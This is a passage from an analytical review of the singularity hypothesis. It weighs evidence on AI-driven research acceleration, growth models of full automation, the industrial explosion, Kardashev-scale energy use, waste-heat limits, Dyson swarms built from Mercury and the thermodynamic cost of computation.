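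Cotra's argument also implies that AI has to supply huge amounts of extra labour for each further doubling of the pace, if each doubling takes ten times the labour. About six weeks earlier, Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, had argued mainly that the loop is weak. He calculated that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues had found a much smaller shortfall, less than a factor of two.

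One of Naam's reasons was that progress showed no sign of accelerating, but METR's findings have seriously weakened that reason. In November he replied that Anthropic should publish the evidence, as OpenAI had begun to do. This is a fair demand, but METR's staff saw the evidence and found it persuasive. Naam's figures from inside OpenAI and Google raise a different problem for Cotra, whose extrapolation from benchmark scores assumes that higher scores will keep leading to more real research.

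In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) breaks the loop into three stages and considers what METR's findings imply for each.

- **Better AI supplies more research labour.** Davidson now thinks that this stage is much stronger than he had believed. Labour seems to have grown very fast during a period in which the index rose by only about two years' worth of ordinary progress.
- **More labour adds to total research effort.** If experiments were an extreme bottleneck, extra labour would have achieved almost nothing without faster growth in computing power, and METR's findings count against that. They don't rule out a bottleneck that appears only when progress is several times faster than today, and they say little about algorithms that work only at larger scales. Davidson therefore changed his view only slightly.
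- **More effort produces better AI.** If some of the speed-up in late 2025 came from progress simply being easier than expected, this stage is a bit stronger too.

If AI did not cause the speed-up, and neither hiring nor computing power for experiments grew faster, the remaining explanation is that research pays off better than people thought, which also makes an explosion more likely. Davidson concludes that the evidence favours accelerating progress but that "it could still go either way".

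This seems the most reasonable reading. Naam's data are mainly relevant to the first stage, where Davidson changed his mind most and where Anthropic has withheld much of the evidence. The second stage could stop the loop later, and a doubled pace barely tests it.

Lifland and colleagues, of the AI Futures Project, moved their forecasts further. They all now expect that during 2027 a company will have AI good enough to replace its entire human research staff, unless developers deliberately slow down. In August, the most bullish of them gave this only even odds before 2029. Their new dates rely heavily on METR's estimate, so they are not independent support for it.

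### The mathematical results of 2026

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reached a similar view, partly for a different reason. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he argues from how fast AI has advanced in fields where a program or a person can check the answer. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months.

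AI systems have proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture and shown that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations can blow up. Specialists had failed to solve such problems for years. These results demonstrate that AI can do more than rearrange what people already know, and that a field can change abruptly once AI surpasses its experts.

Mathematics is an unusually favourable case, however. An AI system can try thousands of approaches to a proof, and a proof checker can reject the bad ones with certainty and little computation. Some AI research tasks, such as making code run faster, are similar, and Chan and colleagues expect AI agents to learn quickly on them by testing their own changes. But an idea for training a large model may work in a small experiment and fail at full scale, and finding out can take months and a lot of computing power. In biology, feedback is often even slower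 and noisier.

The famous open problems had accumulated over decades, as mathematicians chose them, stated them precisely and worked out partial results. AI could solve many of them in a few months without being able to produce equally good new questions at the same rate. Deciding which questions to ask is a large part of AI research, and at OpenAI people still make those decisions.

A proof also doesn't usually make the system that found it better at finding the next one. The mathematical results are therefore strong evidence about what AI can do, but weak evidence about the feedback loop. They bear most directly on Davidson's first stage, because a system that can solve hard, well-defined problems can supply a lot of research labour. That labour is still uneven. Chan and colleagues report that in OpenAI's debugging tests, GPT-6 fails some problems from the company's own research that experienced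 people can solve in hours or days.

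## Explosive growth in the whole economy

The broadest version of the singularity hypothesis includes the whole economy in the feedback loop, because an AI system that only improved other AI systems would do little for the supply of houses, food or medicine. If machines can do all the work, output is reinvested in more machines, which produce more output and more ideas. Explosive growth usually means that world output grows by about 30% a year or more, some ten times the recent rate. At 30% a year, output doubles every 2.6 years.

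### Machines in place of workers

In a standard growth model, output Y depends on technology A, capital K (machines and buildings) and labour L:

Y = AK^α L^(1−α)

Economists usually put α at about a third, so doubling the number of machines without adding workers raises output by only 26%. There are too few people to run the extra machines, so investment alone can't keep growth going.

If machines can do everything that workers do, building more machines also adds labour, so output Y rises in proportion to capital K: Y = AK. If the economy reinvests a share s of its output and a share d of its capital wears out each year, capital and output both grow at the rate sA − d.

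For example, suppose $3 worth of machines produces $1 of output a year, and 5% of the machines wear out each year. An economy that reinvests a quarter of its output grows by 3.3% a year, and one that reinvests three-quarters grows by 20%, both without any new ideas. The only limits are how fast machines can build machines and how much of the output people want to consume. Better technology also speeds up growth, so if A doubles, the 20% becomes 45%.

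Trammell and Korinek, who reviewed research on full automation, conclude that automating production would dramatically raise the growth rate even if people still did all the research, but that automating research alone might not. Wages could rise or fall, because workers would get a much smaller share of a much larger total income.

### When the equations reach infinity

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, worked out the conditions under which automation would lead to a singularity. If machines do all production while technology improves at a steady rate, the growth rate rises forever but is finite at every date. If machines do all the research but people still do the production, output reaches infinity at a finite date only if β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, is below 1. Jones estimates that β is 3 for the US economy, in which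 case automating research would not be enough to cause a singularity.

Full automation isn't always necessary, though. Let a be the share of production tasks that machines do and b the share of research tasks. In a simple version of the model, there is a singularity if

b / ((1 − a)β) > 1

If β is 3 and machines do the same share of the tasks in production and research, that share must exceed three-quarters for the condition to hold. If machines do all of the production and any of the research, the condition holds however large β is, because each new idea raises the rate at which machines multiply. Trammell found an error in the published proof of the condition and supplied a correct proof.

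This result depends on the assumption that enough automated work can make up for any shortage of human work. Under this assumption, an airline could make up for a shortage of pilots by buying enough planes. Aghion and his coauthors think it more natural to assume that the airline couldn't, in which case a singularity requires machines to do every task.

### The tasks that are left

Thorstad's point about bottlenecks in research applies to production too. Suppose building a house takes 100 days, with tasks done in a fixed sequence, and machines speed up the tasks that take up 90 of those days.

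| Speed of the automated tasks | Days to build the house | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as fast | 19 | 5.3-fold |
| 100 times as fast | 10.9 | 9.2-fold |
| Instant | 10 | 10-fold |

Going from a hundredfold speed-up to an infinite one saves less than a day.

A whole economy is more flexible than this, because people who lose their jobs can move to tasks that still need them. How much that helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, ε, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If machines supply unlimited amounts of 90% of tasks and everyone moves to the other 10%, the model of Aghion and colleagues implies that output can rise by at most a factor of 10^(1/(1−ε)). That is tenfold if ε is 0, a hundredfold if it is 0.5 and 100,000-fold if it is 0.8. If ε is 1 or more, there is no limit. So people who agree about which jobs AI can do may still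 disagree widely about growth. Nobody has measured ε for an economy in which machines do 90% of the work.

Automation can also continue without explosive growth. In one of their examples, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. Output grows at a steady rate, and people still earn about two-thirds of all income even though their share of the tasks shrinks towards zero. Automated goods become so cheap that people spend little of their income on them. The economist William Baumol described a similar effect in the 1960s, now known as Baumol's cost disease, in which industries with slow productivity growth take up a growing share of the economy.

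Computing is a good historical example. The fastest machine of 2016 did about 10^11 times as many operations per second as a computer of 1943, yet economic growth did not speed up. Jones points out that people have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive. This is strong evidence that the brake has worked so far, but weaker evidence about AI, because earlier computers could do only a narrow range of tasks, however fast they became.

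Some limits on growth would remain even if machines did all the work. Thermodynamics, for instance, restricts how efficient a power station can be, however intelligent its designer. Incentives to invent could also weaken, because a company would earn little from an invention that became obsolete almost at once. Any research that still needed people might then stop.

### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that a singularity was already on its way. The outcome in his model again depends on whether ε is above 1, this time between computers and software on one side and labour and everything else on the other. In a simulation with ε at 1.25 and capital improving by 10% a year, growth becomes explosive after about 70 years. Almost all income eventually goes to capital, but wages also grow faster and faster.

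Nordhaus derived six signs to look for and compared them with American data up to about 2015.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour (ε above 1) | About 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth is rising | Peaked in the 1950s; 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
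| Capital is growing ever faster than output | Ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information technology is a rising share of capital | Rising, but far from dominant | Positive |
| Productivity is speeding up outside the computer industry | No broad acceleration | Negative |

The last test checks whether official statistics miss gains from computers. If the statistics did miss them, industries that use computers should show unexplained growth, but they don't.

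Even the two positive results put the singularity, which Nordhaus defines as growth above 20% a year, far in the future. In the simulation, growth passes 20% when capital receives about 80% of income. Capital's share would reach that level around 2100 if it kept rising at the recent rate. The result based on information technology's share of capital puts the singularity more than a century away.

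In a separate test covering 89 categories of consumer spending since 1929, people tended to spend a slightly smaller share of their money on things whose prices fell fastest. This is Baumol's effect again, but it slowed growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year.

These tests are sensible for checking whether an explosion has begun. They are much less useful for predicting one, because the dates come from extending straight lines, and AI that could do most jobs would change ε. The data also end before large language models existed, and the final version Nordhaus published in 2021 was still too early to capture their effects. AI would probably show up first in the fifth sign, since spending on AI hardware has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. It has had little visible effect on the growth figures so far. According to Jones, American growth has stayed near 2% a year for 150 years.

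### Loops that cross between sectors

A sector whose own feedback loop is too weak to explode can still be part of an explosion if it and other sectors help each other improve. Suppose that a 1% improvement in software or robotics makes that sector's technology improve 0.6% faster. On its own, each sector's percentage growth slows, because its rate of improvement rises by less than its level. Now suppose that a 1% improvement in each sector also makes the other improve 0.5% faster. If both get 1% better, both improve 1.1% faster, and their percentage growth accelerates.

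Davidson and Halperin, with Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, generalize this condition to any number of sectors. They combine two kinds of feedback loop. In the technological loop, research in one sector makes research in another more productive, as when better software helps chip designers. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

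This is why 5% automation outside software was enough in their simulation. But the simulation is simple and fitted to trends in AI progress, so its six-year timeline is not a forecast.

Cunningham and colleagues note that an economic loop already runs inside individual AI companies, where better models bring in revenue that buys more chips. The loop through the whole economy is slower and requires AI that is good at more than improving algorithms.

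The GATE model, which Epoch AI released in 2025, also connects AI development to the wider economy. In the model, computing power determines how many tasks AI can do, automation raises output, and investors decide how much of that output to spend on more computing power. Very fast investment is more expensive, so the economy can't automate all at once. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), an earlier review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, concluded that explosive growth was plausible if AI could replace most human labour, but that high confidence in it was not justified.

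### A century of progress in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates how much technology would improve in the ten years after AI matches human researchers. It starts from Jones's equation, with λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4. If the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, technology improves by 1.25% a year, and after a century at that rate it is about 3.5 times as good.

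To fit that century into a decade, progress has to go ten times as fast:

1. Because researchers partly duplicate each other's work, a tenfold pace takes about 21.5 times as much research effort.
2. Ideas then get harder to find ten times as quickly, so effort has to keep growing by 40% a year, or 29-fold over the decade.
3. Together these come to about 620 times today's effort.

MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this with the growth of AI. In their conservative scenario, training runs stop getting bigger and there is no software feedback loop, but AI research effort grows fivefold a year. That is a ten-million-fold increase over a decade, enough for more than 300 years of progress. (A later passage gives ten-billion-fold for what seems to be the same scenario, which doesn't match their table.) To allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, they raise the increase needed for a century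 of progress in a decade to 10,000-fold, which the conservative scenario still easily exceeds. They think such progress is more likely than not.

The apparently enormous margin depends on extra thinking remaining useful. MacAskill and Moorhouse adjust for laboratories and equipment by assuming that enough thought can make up for any shortage of them, as in the example of the planes and pilots. In a footnote, they try a formula in which extra researchers become useless more quickly. A ten-million-fold increase in effort then raises the pace only about 13-fold, even if ideas get no harder to find. They concede that the case is no longer clear under this formula.

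They also average progress across fields, so great advances in mathematics and computer science could offset a lack of progress in medicine. Averaging is a reasonable way to measure knowledge, but living standards would depend most on the fields that lag behind. The estimate is therefore more convincing for science than for output.

### Robots that build robots

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect faster technological progress to lead to an industrial explosion, in which robots build factories that build more robots. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, divide it into three stages:

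1. **AI directs human workers.** Cameras and earpieces could give each worker expert advice, AI could organise whole firms better, and office workers could move to manual jobs. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this would raise physical output about tenfold, once.
2. **Robots replace the workers.** Factories can then copy themselves, and the first doubling of the robot population takes about a year.
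3. **Tiny machines take over.** Small things are quicker to build than large ones, so doubling times might eventually fall to weeks or days. Fruit flies, which have brains and can move things around, can double in days.

The speed of the second stage depends on how quickly robots get cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings of the robot population. If the growth rate doubles after every three doublings of the population, and the first of these takes a year, the population grows 512-fold in just over five years and in theory becomes infinite after six. They present this as a rough research note, and the figures for robots come mostly from other industries.

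Binder (2026) gives a more detailed estimate in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, using US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment it uses. Binder added the robots and chips needed to replace all human labour, then used a method developed by von Neumann to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy could grow. At that rate, physical output would double about once a year, even with 2017 production methods.

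| Estimate | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| World output in recent decades | 21 years |
| Number of robots, most recent doubling | 6 years |
| Automated factories (MacAskill and Moorhouse) | 2.5 years |
| Automated economy, half of output reinvested (Binder) | 20 months |
| Automated economy, maximum growth (Binder) | About 1 year |
| Robots at first (Davidson and Hadshar) | About 1 year |

Such fast growth comes mainly from reinvestment. Today people consume about four-fifths of output, and most investment only replaces worn-out equipment, since extra factories would have no workers. Robots are a small part of the total cost, so even a tenfold rise in their price would hardly matter.

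Getting started would take longer, because few suitable robots exist and expanding the electricity supply takes time. In Binder's simulations of the build-up, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two.

The calculation seems sound, but it assumes AI that can do any job a person can, and Binder says today's systems are not close to that. It also measures the quantity of physical goods rather than their value. American farming, for example, produces far more food than it did when it employed a large part of the workforce, but it now makes up less than 1% of GDP. Factories could likewise double their output every year while GDP grew much more slowly, because people would spend most of their money on whatever machines still couldn't provide.

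Binder accepts that some tasks may be hard to automate. But if people still have to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 can move to it, and production can grow 20-fold before labour runs short. Binder expects machines to have learned the last tasks by then. The weak-link brake rests on the same arithmetic, so the disagreement is about whether automating the last tasks will take years or decades.

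### Whether people and organisations set the pace

Changing how people work might be the most important task left. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that human and organisational change, more than AI's capabilities, will determine how quickly its effects arrive. They accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly. But they see a growing gap between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks, which most organisations have plenty of.

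MacAskill and Moorhouse give Pfizer's Covid vaccine as an example of such a delay. In 2020 the key American meeting on authorising it took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the regulator has to give at least 15 days' notice. Faster laboratory work would not have shortened that wait. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the wider problem by imagining the century after 1925 compressed into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

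MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that slow institutions make rapid change dangerous but don't prevent it. Binder goes further and argues that slow adoption could delay an industrial explosion by only a few years. Generative AI has already spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did. If one country banned self-building factories, others would have a strong reason to allow them, because a two-year lead in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production.

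Competition is a good argument against a permanent halt but a weaker one for a short delay, since every country would still have to find land, connect power stations and decide who is liable when a robot kills someone. The length of the delay also depends heavily on whether AI has to fit into existing organisations. A hospital that adopts AI has to retrain its staff and rewrite its rules, but a new factory with no employees has far less to change. Explosive growth, if it comes, is therefore likely to start in mining, manufacturing and energy, and to reach hospitals, schools and courts much later.

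## Energy use from planetary to stellar scale

Factories that build more factories would also need more and more energy. The Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the power they use, is the usual way to describe how far such growth could go. The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed it in 1964 while estimating how strong a radio signal another civilisation could send. A Type I civilisation would use about as much power as humanity did at the time, 4 × 10^12 watts. A Type II civilisation would use the full output of its star, 4 × 10^26 watts, and a Type III civilisation that of its galaxy, 4 × 10^37 watts.

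Later writers redefined Type I as a planet's worth of power, which humanity has not reached. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested decimal steps in 1973, and people now usually write them as a formula:

K = (log₁₀ P − 6)/10

where P is power in watts. Each extra 0.1 means ten times as much power, so Type 1.0 is 10^16 watts and Type 2.0 is 10^26. These are round numbers. The sunlight reaching Earth is about 1.7 × 10^17 watts, and the Sun's full output, 3.8 × 10^26, comes to 2.06.

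*Kardashev's Conundrum* (Gurovich, 2026) uses energy statistics from Our World in Data to put the world's power use in 2024 at 20.16 trillion watts, which gives a K of 0.73 on the Kardashev scale. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) uses an International Energy Agency total that works out to almost the same figure, 20.1 trillion watts. K was about 0.58 in 1800, so it has risen by about 0.15 in more than two centuries. Reaching Type 1.0 would take 500 times as much power as people use today.

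### How the growth rate sets the dates

Kardashev assumed that energy use would grow by 1% a year, which would make humanity Type II after 3,200 years and Type III after 5,800. This was a cautious choice, since he also cited a projection of 3–4% a year. At a constant yearly growth rate a, going from power P₀ to power P takes

t = ln(P/P₀) / ln(1 + a) years

The Sun's output is 19 trillion times the power people use now, which is only 44 doublings. The table shows how many years it would take to reach each level, starting from 2 × 10^13 watts.

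| Growth per year | Type 1.0 | All sunlight reaching Earth | The Sun's full output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 620 | 910 | 3,070 |
| 2% | 310 | 460 | 1,540 |
| 15% | 44 | 65 | 219 |
| 30% | 24 | 35 | 117 |
| 100% | 9 | 13 | 44 |

The dates depend far more on the growth rate than on the exact target. Raising the target tenfold adds about 230 years at 1% growth, but only nine years at 30%. Explosive growth therefore turns a scale of millennia into one of decades. (It can't do the same for Type III, because the galaxy is about 100,000 light years across.)

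The fast rows assume that energy use grows as quickly as economic output, but since 1973 output has grown by about 3.4% a year and energy use by about 2%. At the same ratio, 30% growth in output would mean about 18% growth in energy use, which would take 185 years to reach the Sun's full output. In an economy of self-copying factories, though, energy use might keep pace with economic output, because the economy would grow mainly by making more physical things.

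Nachtrieb and Smith take their 15% annual growth rate from the recent growth in AI's electricity use. They estimate that AI used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024 and expect it to use as much as everything else combined by about 2050. Their data seem to cover all data centres, not only AI, and their own growth rates imply a date closer to 2059. A small industry can easily grow by 15% a year for a while, but sustaining that rate for another three decades would depend on the same feedback loops as the rest of the hypothesis.

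### Waste heat

Exponential growth can exhaust even enormous stocks of fuel. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that the oceans contain enough deuterium, a form of hydrogen that fusion reactors could burn, to last 25 billion years at today's rate of energy use. If energy use grew by 2% a year, the same stock would last about 1,000 years, and at 15% only about 150. The heat released by using this energy would become a problem long before the fuel ran out.

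Nearly all the energy that people use on a planet ends up as heat, whether it first drives a motor or a computer chip. Fossil and nuclear fuels release energy that would otherwise have stayed locked up, so the planet has to become warmer to radiate the extra heat into space. Balbi and Lingam (2025), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, model this with a simple energy balance. With their figures for Earth, the warming in degrees Celsius is

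ΔT = 288 × [(1 + Q/238)^(1/4) − 1]

Here Q is waste heat in watts per square metre, 238 is the sunlight Earth absorbs, in the same units, and 288 is Earth's average temperature in kelvin. Q is now about 0.04, which warms the planet by roughly a hundredth of a degree. Greenhouse gases from human activity trap 2.7 watts per square metre, so waste heat is a negligible part of climate change today.

Balbi and Lingam consider two thresholds of planetary warming. Warming of about 6°C might make ecosystems collapse worldwide, and warming of about 42°C could make the planet start losing its water to space. By their formula, reaching the first threshold takes almost exactly 10^16 watts, so a civilisation that reached Type 1.0 with fusion power on the ground would heat its planet by about 6°C. Reaching the second takes about nine times as much power.

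They conclude that growth in energy use of about 1% a year makes a planet uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years of the start of exponential growth, which they put at around 1800 for humanity. Their formula gives about 970 years for the first threshold and 1,180 for the second. Starting from today's energy use, 2% growth would reach the thresholds in about 310 and 420 years, and 30% growth would reach them in 24 and 32 years.

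Balbi and Lingam also calculate that no civilisation confined to an Earth-like planet could get beyond about 0.9 on the Kardashev scale, but this looks like a mistake in the units. A rating of 0.9 corresponds to 10^15 watts, or 2 watts per square metre, which by their own formula warms the planet by only 0.6°C. They seem to have entered the limits on sunlight as multiples of what Earth receives instead of in watts per square metre. Correcting this raises the maximum to about 1.2.

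But even 0.6°C matters to people living through it. Dutil and Dumas (2007), in *Sustainability*, set a much stricter limit of 1 watt per square metre and calculated that 2% growth would reach it within a century. They spread the heat over the disc that Earth presents to the Sun, which has a quarter of the planet's surface area. If the heat is spread over the whole surface, the same growth would reach the limit about 160 years from now.

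Better technology on the ground would delay the thresholds only a little. If machines gave off a tenth as much waste heat for the same work, the thresholds would come 230 years later at 1% growth and nine years later at 30%. Solar panels add less heat than fusion because the ground would have absorbed most of the sunlight they catch anyway. Their added heat comes only from light that Earth would have reflected, and it is at most 30% of the power they produce. Using solar instead of fusion would delay the thresholds by only 120 years at 1% growth and by less than five at 30%.

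Moving industry into space removes the limit set by waste heat, because a factory in orbit radiates its heat into space. Only power that people beam down and use on the ground still warms the planet. In Balbi and Lingam's view, a growing civilisation either overheats its planet, stops growing, or moves its energy use elsewhere. An automated economy that doubled its energy use every year would have to choose among these after about nine years.

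Some companies already plan to put data centres in orbit. The rocket company SpaceX applied in January 2026 for permission to launch up to a million satellites for this purpose, according to *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), a notice from the FCC, the American communications regulator. SpaceX called them a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization". Even if every satellite used a megawatt, the million together would raise K by only about 0.002 and use one part in 380 trillion of the Sun's output. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) finds that the main attraction is cheaper energy, because sunlight in the right orbits is stronger and steadier than on the ground. Waste heat has little to do with the commercial argument.

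### Taking Mercury apart

To capture a large part of the Sun's output, a civilisation would have to surround the Sun with collectors. The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed this in 1960 and suggested that astronomers could search for waste heat from such structures around other stars. A solid shell would be unstable, so most later designs use a Dyson swarm, a cloud of separate collectors in orbit. Dyson's version needed about as much material as Jupiter contains, according to *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* (2026), but a swarm closer to the star can be much smaller and lighter.

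Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculate how long it would take to build a Dyson swarm from Mercury, which is close to the Sun and rich in metal. Half the planet's mass, spread over a sphere the size of its orbit, would make a layer of iron half a millimetre thick. Lifting all of Mercury against its own gravity takes as much energy as the Sun gives off in 80 minutes. The builders can't collect that energy at first, so each batch of collectors must power the construction of the next.

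The calculation rests on these assumptions:

- The collectors deliver a third of the sunlight they catch to Mercury as usable power.
- The project starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface.
- A tenth of the power lifts material into space, and the rest goes into processing or is lost.
- Turning the material into collectors and putting them into the right orbits takes five years.
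- Half of the planet's material is suitable for collectors.
- Machines do all the work, including making more machines.

A square kilometre at Mercury's distance from the Sun receives about 9 billion watts. After losses, 0.3 billion watts are left for lifting, enough to launch 34 kilograms of material a second. In a year, that provides enough for about 140 square kilometres of new collectors, so the swarm could grow almost 700-fold in each five-year round. Covering the whole sphere requires 4.2 × 10^16 square kilometres of collectors, which would take about six rounds to build. In Armstrong and Sandberg's simulation, the process takes 31 years and 85 days, and most of the planet is dismantled in the last four years.

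Their argument that the details hardly matter as long as the feedback loop works is true of only some details. Starting with a thousand times as many panels would save only about one round, but if processing took 20 years instead of five, the project would take about a century. Their assumptions also make the swarm grow almost fourfold a year, while Binder's fastest automated economy on Earth doubles each year. If the swarm also doubled each year, the project would take about 55 years.

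The self-copying machines are the most uncertain part of the Mercury plan. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people can eventually imitate anything in nature, including reproduction, and automate any task that a person can perform. NASA designed a self-replicating lunar factory in 1980, but a self-copying space probe designed in detail that same year would have taken 500 years to make one copy, mostly because it would have gathered fuel so slowly. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) describes a fully robotic version as beyond current technology and proposes that astronauts supervise the machines instead. AI that could run a whole factory would supply much of what is missing, so the Mercury plan would in effect extend the industrial explosion into space.

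Heat would also limit how quickly Mercury could be dismantled. In *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, the blogger thequantummilkman points out that the plan eventually directs a significant part of the Sun's power at one small planet. The Sun's full output would heat Mercury's surface to about 97,000 kelvin, while the most heat-resistant material melts at around 4,000. If every joule of lifting produces a joule of waste heat, removing the whole planet takes at least 53 years with the surface at no more than 4,000 kelvin, and about 850 years if it has to stay below 2,000, where rock melts. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that only a tenth of the power goes to lifting, which could make the delay up to nine times longer.

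This is a strong objection to dismantling all of Mercury in 31 years, but a weak one to building a swarm. Armstrong and Sandberg thought the most likely collector was a film a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a frame of struts. If a complete swarm needed only a hundredth of Mercury's mass, the 850 years would fall to 14. Builders could also put the swarm closer to the Sun. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) places one at ten times the Sun's radius, where it would need less than 1% of Mercury's mass, though the sunlight there is about 70 times as strong as at Mercury.

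The swarm would then need steering and repair. *Dust to Dust* (2026) finds that a complete swarm would destroy itself almost immediately if its parts drifted unguided on random orbits, since each collision would produce fragments that cause more collisions. *Ground to Dust* (2025) adds that steering uses up propellant and repairs lose some material, which would matter over millions of years. Better arrangements might reduce this work. According to *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable* (2026), reflectors that use the pressure of sunlight could follow parallel orbits that rarely cross. These problems affect how long the swarm would last but do little to slow its construction.

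### The record of energy use

Estimates of when humanity will reach higher levels of the Kardashev scale assume that energy use will keep growing by a constant percentage for centuries. The record since the 1960s gives little support to this assumption. Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis (2025), in *Projections of Earth's technosphere: Luminosity and mass as limits to growth*, note that a well-known projection from the 1970s used a growth rate of 7% a year, which matched the data at the time, but growth has since slowed to around 2%.

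Gurovich goes further with the same record, concluding that growth in energy use is "sub-exponential" and that Dyson swarms are therefore unlikely to exist anywhere. An exponential curve growing by 2.01% a year fits the data from 1965 to 2024 well, but so does a straight line rising by 0.24 trillion watts a year. If growth followed the straight line, humanity's energy use would take 1.6 quadrillion years to reach the Sun's output, long after the Sun has burned out.

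The data don't support this, because both curves fit equally well and sixty years of data can't show which would hold for a thousand. Gurovich also presents the rejection of Kardashev's 1% growth rate as evidence against the scale, although energy use grew faster than Kardashev assumed. The underlying figures look sound, but the stated margin of 0.03 points on the 2.01% growth estimate is too narrow, as Gurovich concedes, because it treats each year as independent of the one before. Comparing only the first and last years gives 2.4%. Gurovich's proposed replacement for the scale divides world energy use by the computing speed of the Bitcoin network, which mostly measures progress in Bitcoin-mining hardware.

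The slow growth of energy use per person is a better reason for doubt. The world used about 1,500 watts per person in 1965 and 2,500 in 2024, an increase of 0.9% a year. Population growth accounted for almost two-thirds of the growth in total energy use. The UN expects the population to peak in the 2080s, and after that total energy use would grow by less than 1% a year even if the trend per person continued. At 0.9% a year, it would take about 3,400 years to reach the Sun's full output.

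In a fully automated economy, however, machines would use most of the energy, so population would no longer limit growth. The past record is a good guide only if the economy does not become fully automated.

### Ten futures for the year 3000

In *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu (2024) developed ten scenarios for Earth in 1,000 years and tried to avoid extending any single trend. They listed basic ways an economy, a government and a society could work, such as having scarce or plentiful resources, or rule by one, few, all or none. They then combined these with different kinds of technology, discarded contradictory combinations and merged similar ones. Of the ten scenarios, three have stopped growing, two have collapsed and then stabilized, one alternates between growth and collapse, and four are still growing.

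The table gives the energy use of five of them, as listed in the follow-up by Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis.

| Scenario | Energy use compared with today | K | Where people or machines use resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living with the Land | One-twentieth | 0.60 | Earth |
| Golden Age | 1.3 times | 0.74 | Venus to Neptune |
| Wild West | 13 times | 0.84 | Earth to the asteroid belt |
| Sword of Damocles | 33 times | 0.88 | Venus to the Kuiper belt |
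| Deus Ex Machina | 17,000 times | 1.15 | Mercury to the edge of the solar wind |

Only the Deus Ex Machina scenario, in which artificial intelligences expand into space, exceeds Type 1.0 on the Kardashev scale. In the Golden Age scenario, civilisation reaches Neptune while using only a third more energy than today, so spreading through the solar system need not require power close to a star's total output. Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis therefore treat the scale as a limit on the starlight available within a given region, rather than a path that civilisations must follow.

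The number of scenarios of each kind does not show how likely that kind is, and Haqq-Misra and colleagues stress that none of the ten is a forecast. The set also omits faster growth in energy use, the case that matters most for the singularity hypothesis. Even Deus Ex Machina averages growth of only about 1% a year, the rate that Kardashev chose in 1964.

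## The physical limits of computation

Physics limits how much computing a given amount of power can support and how fast a given amount of matter can compute. Together, these limits cap any intelligence explosion that depends on hardware.

### The cost of erasing a bit

In the 1950s von Neumann guessed that every logical operation in a computer must give off some minimum amount of heat. As Lloyd recounts in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, this was wrong, and the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that only operations that lose information must give off heat. Changing a 0 to a 1 and a 1 to a 0 loses no information, because repeating the step undoes it. Resetting a memory cell to 0 whatever it held before does lose information, because the earlier value can no longer be determined from the cell.

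The minimum follows from thermodynamics. A cell that might hold a 0 or a 1 has two possible states, and after the reset it has one. Its entropy, which measures how many states are possible, has fallen by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin). Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much, and at temperature T that takes heat of at least

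E = kT ln 2

The Landauer limit is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. At 300 kelvin, about the temperature of a warm room, it is 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit. The Sun emits 3.8 × 10^26 joules a second, so its whole output could power about 1.3 × 10^47 erasures a second at that temperature.

The minimum energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to temperature, so a computer at 3 kelvin, close to the temperature of space today, could erase 100 times as many bits as one at room temperature with the same energy. To gain this advantage, the computer needs somewhere cold to send its heat. Refrigerating it in a warm room doesn't help, because pumping the heat out into the room uses at least as much energy as the cold saves.

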